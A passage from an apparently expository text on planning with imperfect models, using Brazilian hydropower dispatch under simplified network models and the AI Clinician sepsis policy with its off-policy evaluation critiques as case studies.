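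The standard planning method is stochastic dual dynamic programming (SDDP). It approximates the expected future cost from below with straight lines, which requires the cost to be a convex function of the amount of stored water. Each round simulates the reservoirs forwards under random river inflows, then works backwards in time, adding lines at the water levels the simulation visited. The lines give a lower bound on the cost, and simulating the resulting policy gives an estimated upper bound. SDDP stops when the gap between the bounds is small. Like the stopping tests for value iteration, this gap measures only how well the planner has solved its model.

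*Assessing the Cost of Network Simplifications in Long-Term Hydrothermal Dispatch Planning Models* (Rosemberg, Street and colleagues, 2021) describes how Brazil's operator planned with a simplified model of the power network, then used a more detailed one to choose what to implement. The simplified model respects the capacity of each line but ignores Kirchhoff's voltage law, which determines how power divides between routes. For example, if a power station supplies a city through a direct line and a detour made of two lines, all three identical, two thirds of the power takes the direct line. If each line can carry 100 megawatts, the station can deliver only 150 before the direct line is full, but a plan that ignores the law would allow 200.

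*On the cost and side effects of time inconsistency* (Brigatto, Street and Valladão, 2016) calls a policy time-consistent only if the operator will implement its planned decisions. The Brazilian procedure does not meet this condition, because the detailed network can rule out decisions the plan relied on.

Rosemberg and colleagues measured the cost by planning with five network models and simulating each resulting policy on a realistic alternating-current (AC) network. They used the same 3,000 inflow scenarios for every policy. One test system was a loop of three connection points, or buses, and the other had 28 buses and used realistic data from Bolivia. Costs are in millions of dollars.

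| Network model used for planning | Three buses: planned | Three buses: implemented | Bolivia: planned | Bolivia: implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line capacities only | 43.2 | 54.7 | 0.587 | 0.687 |
| Second-order cone | 45.0 | 54.9 | 0.608 | 0.609 |
| Semidefinite | 45.5 | 48.3 | – | – |
| Linear (DC) | 43.4 | 48.9 | 0.587 | 0.645 |
| DC with line losses | 45.4 | 48.1 | 0.613 | 0.609 |

When the plan included only line capacities, the implemented cost exceeded the planned cost by 26.4% in the three-bus system and 17.1% in the Bolivian system. The plan undervalued stored water because it assumed that hydropower could always reach customers. The reservoirs ran low, so the simulated operator had to use expensive fuel or cut off supply.

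These percentages are prediction errors, not performance losses. In the earlier three-part split, they are the difference between what the model predicts for the chosen policy and what that policy achieves. The two measures can rank models differently. In the three-bus case, the second-order cone model had a smaller prediction error than the line-capacity model (21.7% versus 26.4%), but its policy was no cheaper to implement. In Bolivia, the DC model with losses overestimated its policy's cost by 0.6%, yet that cost was statistically indistinguishable from the cheapest policy's.

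The same results also give approximate bounds on the true loss, which is rarely possible in applied work. The line-capacity, cone and semidefinite models permit everything that the AC network permits, and more, so their optimal planned costs cannot exceed the optimal cost on the AC network. Any implemented cost is at least as high as that optimum. For Bolivia, the optimum therefore lies between 0.608 and 0.609, and planning with line capacities alone costs about 13% more than necessary. On three buses, the optimum lies between 45.5 and 48.1, and the excess is between 14% and 20%. The accuracy of these bounds depends on the simulations and on how closely SDDP converged.

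Running the line-capacity model for longer would not have removed this loss, but better models took much longer to solve. For Bolivia, planning took 5 minutes with line capacities, 54 minutes with the lossy DC model and 119 minutes with the cone model. Rosemberg and colleagues stopped the semidefinite run after four weeks because it had not converged well enough. SDDP can't use the full AC model because that model isn't convex. An operator may therefore have to choose between solving a poor model almost exactly and solving a good one incompletely.

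The experiment isolates the effect of simplifying the network, because planning and operation shared all other simplifications, including the model of river inflows. After the usual planning, an extra step refined the future-cost function at the reservoir levels that the system would reach under AC operation. This reduces errors from a mismatch between the states used in planning and those visited later.

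The inflow model can be wrong too. In *Assessing the Optimistic Bias in the Natural Inflow Forecasts*, Brigatto, Street and colleagues (2024) report that hydropower supplied about 61.4% of Brazil's electricity in 2024, and they call for monitoring of the forecasts. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts*, by Brigatto, Street and Dias Garcia, studies how a persistent optimistic bias affects generation and electricity prices. Expecting too much rain makes stored water look less valuable. The simplified network has the same effect, so the two errors are likely to reinforce each other.

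### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about doses and timing. In 2018 Komorowski and his colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy computed from hospital records for choosing these doses.

*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) replicated the system and describes the computation, which groups patients' measurements into 750 states and divides the doses into 25 combinations, with one decision every four hours. The reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death. Value iteration then finds the best policy under the transition frequencies in the records.

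Planning error is negligible in a problem as small as the AI Clinician's. One backup needs at most about 14 million multiplications, so even at a discount factor of 0.99, an ordinary computer can reduce the error a thousandfold in seconds. The doubts about the AI Clinician concern the estimated model and how its developers evaluated the policy.

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports a 2019 criticism that the method may recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients. Common treatments for such patients have consistently poor outcomes in the records, while a rare treatment may look good by chance. For example, suppose five treatments each have a true death rate of 22.5% and were each given to 15 patients. The lowest of the five observed rates will be about 11% on average. A planner that relies on the records would choose the treatment with the lowest rate and predict that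 it would halve the number of deaths.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to a critique by Jeter and colleagues, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) pointed out that they had excluded rarely used treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. This reduces the problem of recommending treatments that doctors seldom used, but in the other 237 states doctors had chosen the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less.

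More records would reduce chance errors but would not correct for differences between patients that the 750 states leave out. Suppose half the patients in one state are mildly ill, with a death rate of 10%, and half are severely ill, with a death rate of 40%. Doctors at the bedside can tell them apart and give a drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. If the drug has no effect, 37% of treated patients will die, compared with 13% of those untreated. The planner would wrongly estimate that the drug increases deaths, however many records it had.

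Jeter and colleagues also asked how well the estimated transition probabilities fit the data. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues used the model to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with an actual rate of 22.5%. The average number of four-hour steps was 14.51 in the simulation and 14.42 in the records.

This is weak evidence for the recommended treatments. A model built from observed frequencies almost automatically reproduces the average outcome in its own data if the simulated patients start from the same mix of states. The same share of patients moves from each state to the next as in the data, so the same share dies or is discharged. The check could therefore succeed even if the 750 states left out important information. It also tests only the doctors' policy, and a model can be right about one policy and wrong about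 another, as with always-safe and always-risky in the two-state example.

### Judging a treatment policy from old records

Nobody treated patients with the AI Clinician's policy, so its developers estimated the policy's value by weighted importance sampling. This method gives more weight to patients whose doctors made the choices the policy would have made. Few patients receive treatment that matches a long series of recommendations. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time at each step, they would agree with it for 14 steps in a row for only about one patient in 16,000.

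Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of never giving either treatment usually looked better than the doctors' policy under this method. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for the no-treatment policy uses only the healthiest patients, those who never needed either treatment. They argued that the AI Clinician doesn't benefit from this bias, because it recommends higher vasopressor doses on average than doctors gave.

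The reply explains the strange result but also confirms that the method can favour a policy by selecting healthier patients. The policy recommended more vasopressors, which rules out the extreme case in which every patient whose treatment matched the recommendations went untreated. But among patients in the same state who received a high dose, those whose treatment matched could still have been less ill than the rest.

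According to the 2021 replication, the developers also repeated the process 500 times with different divisions of the data and kept the policy that scored best on the test data, so its score was probably partly due to luck. A second dataset from other hospitals can correct for this if it isn't used to choose the policy. But it can't remove a bias in the evaluation method, because the same method has to estimate the policy's value there too.

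Jeter and colleagues also questioned the quality of the second dataset, in which the sepsis rate appeared to be 83.5%. Komorowski and colleagues said that this figure left out more than 900,000 patients without sepsis and that the rate was about 10.4%. They also objected that their critics had tried to reproduce the system with only 5,366 patients and a different model. That is a fair objection to claims about reproducibility, but the problems with the evaluation method do not depend on the attempted reproduction.

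Komorowski and colleagues described the system as a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready for clinical use and needed prospective testing. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presented a second version, which scored higher than both the first version and the doctors under three evaluation methods, all of which again used old records. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) rebuilt the original system on newer data to study whether clinicians would accept its recommendations. It concluded that reliable performance benchmarks were still hard to establish because later systems were also evaluated retrospectively.

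### When nobody observes the optimal policy

A randomised trial could compare the AI Clinician with usual care, but not with the optimal treatment policy, because no patients would receive it. If the trial showed no benefit, the reason could be poor probability estimates, states that were too coarse, or doctors who did not follow the advice.

A policy can also earn exactly what the planner predicted and still fall short of the best one, as always-safe can in the two-state example when the model overstates $p$. The cause of an obvious failure can also be hard to identify. Reservoirs can run low because of a dry year, an optimistic forecast, a simplified network or an SDDP run that stopped too soon. In *Ensuring Reserve Deployment in Hydrothermal Power Systems Planning*, Brigatto (2016) suggested only that simplified planning might have contributed to unexpected reservoir depletion in Brazil.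 Rosemberg and colleagues could isolate the effect of the network model by changing nothing else, but they had to do so in a simulator.

Rare failures are even harder to study. In simulations with noisy sensors and radar-based encounters, the computed policy had 70 near-collisions per million encounters and TCAS had 143. If these were the true rates, detecting the difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 300,000 such encounters with each system. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that radar recordings contain few near-collisions, partly because TCAS already prevents them.
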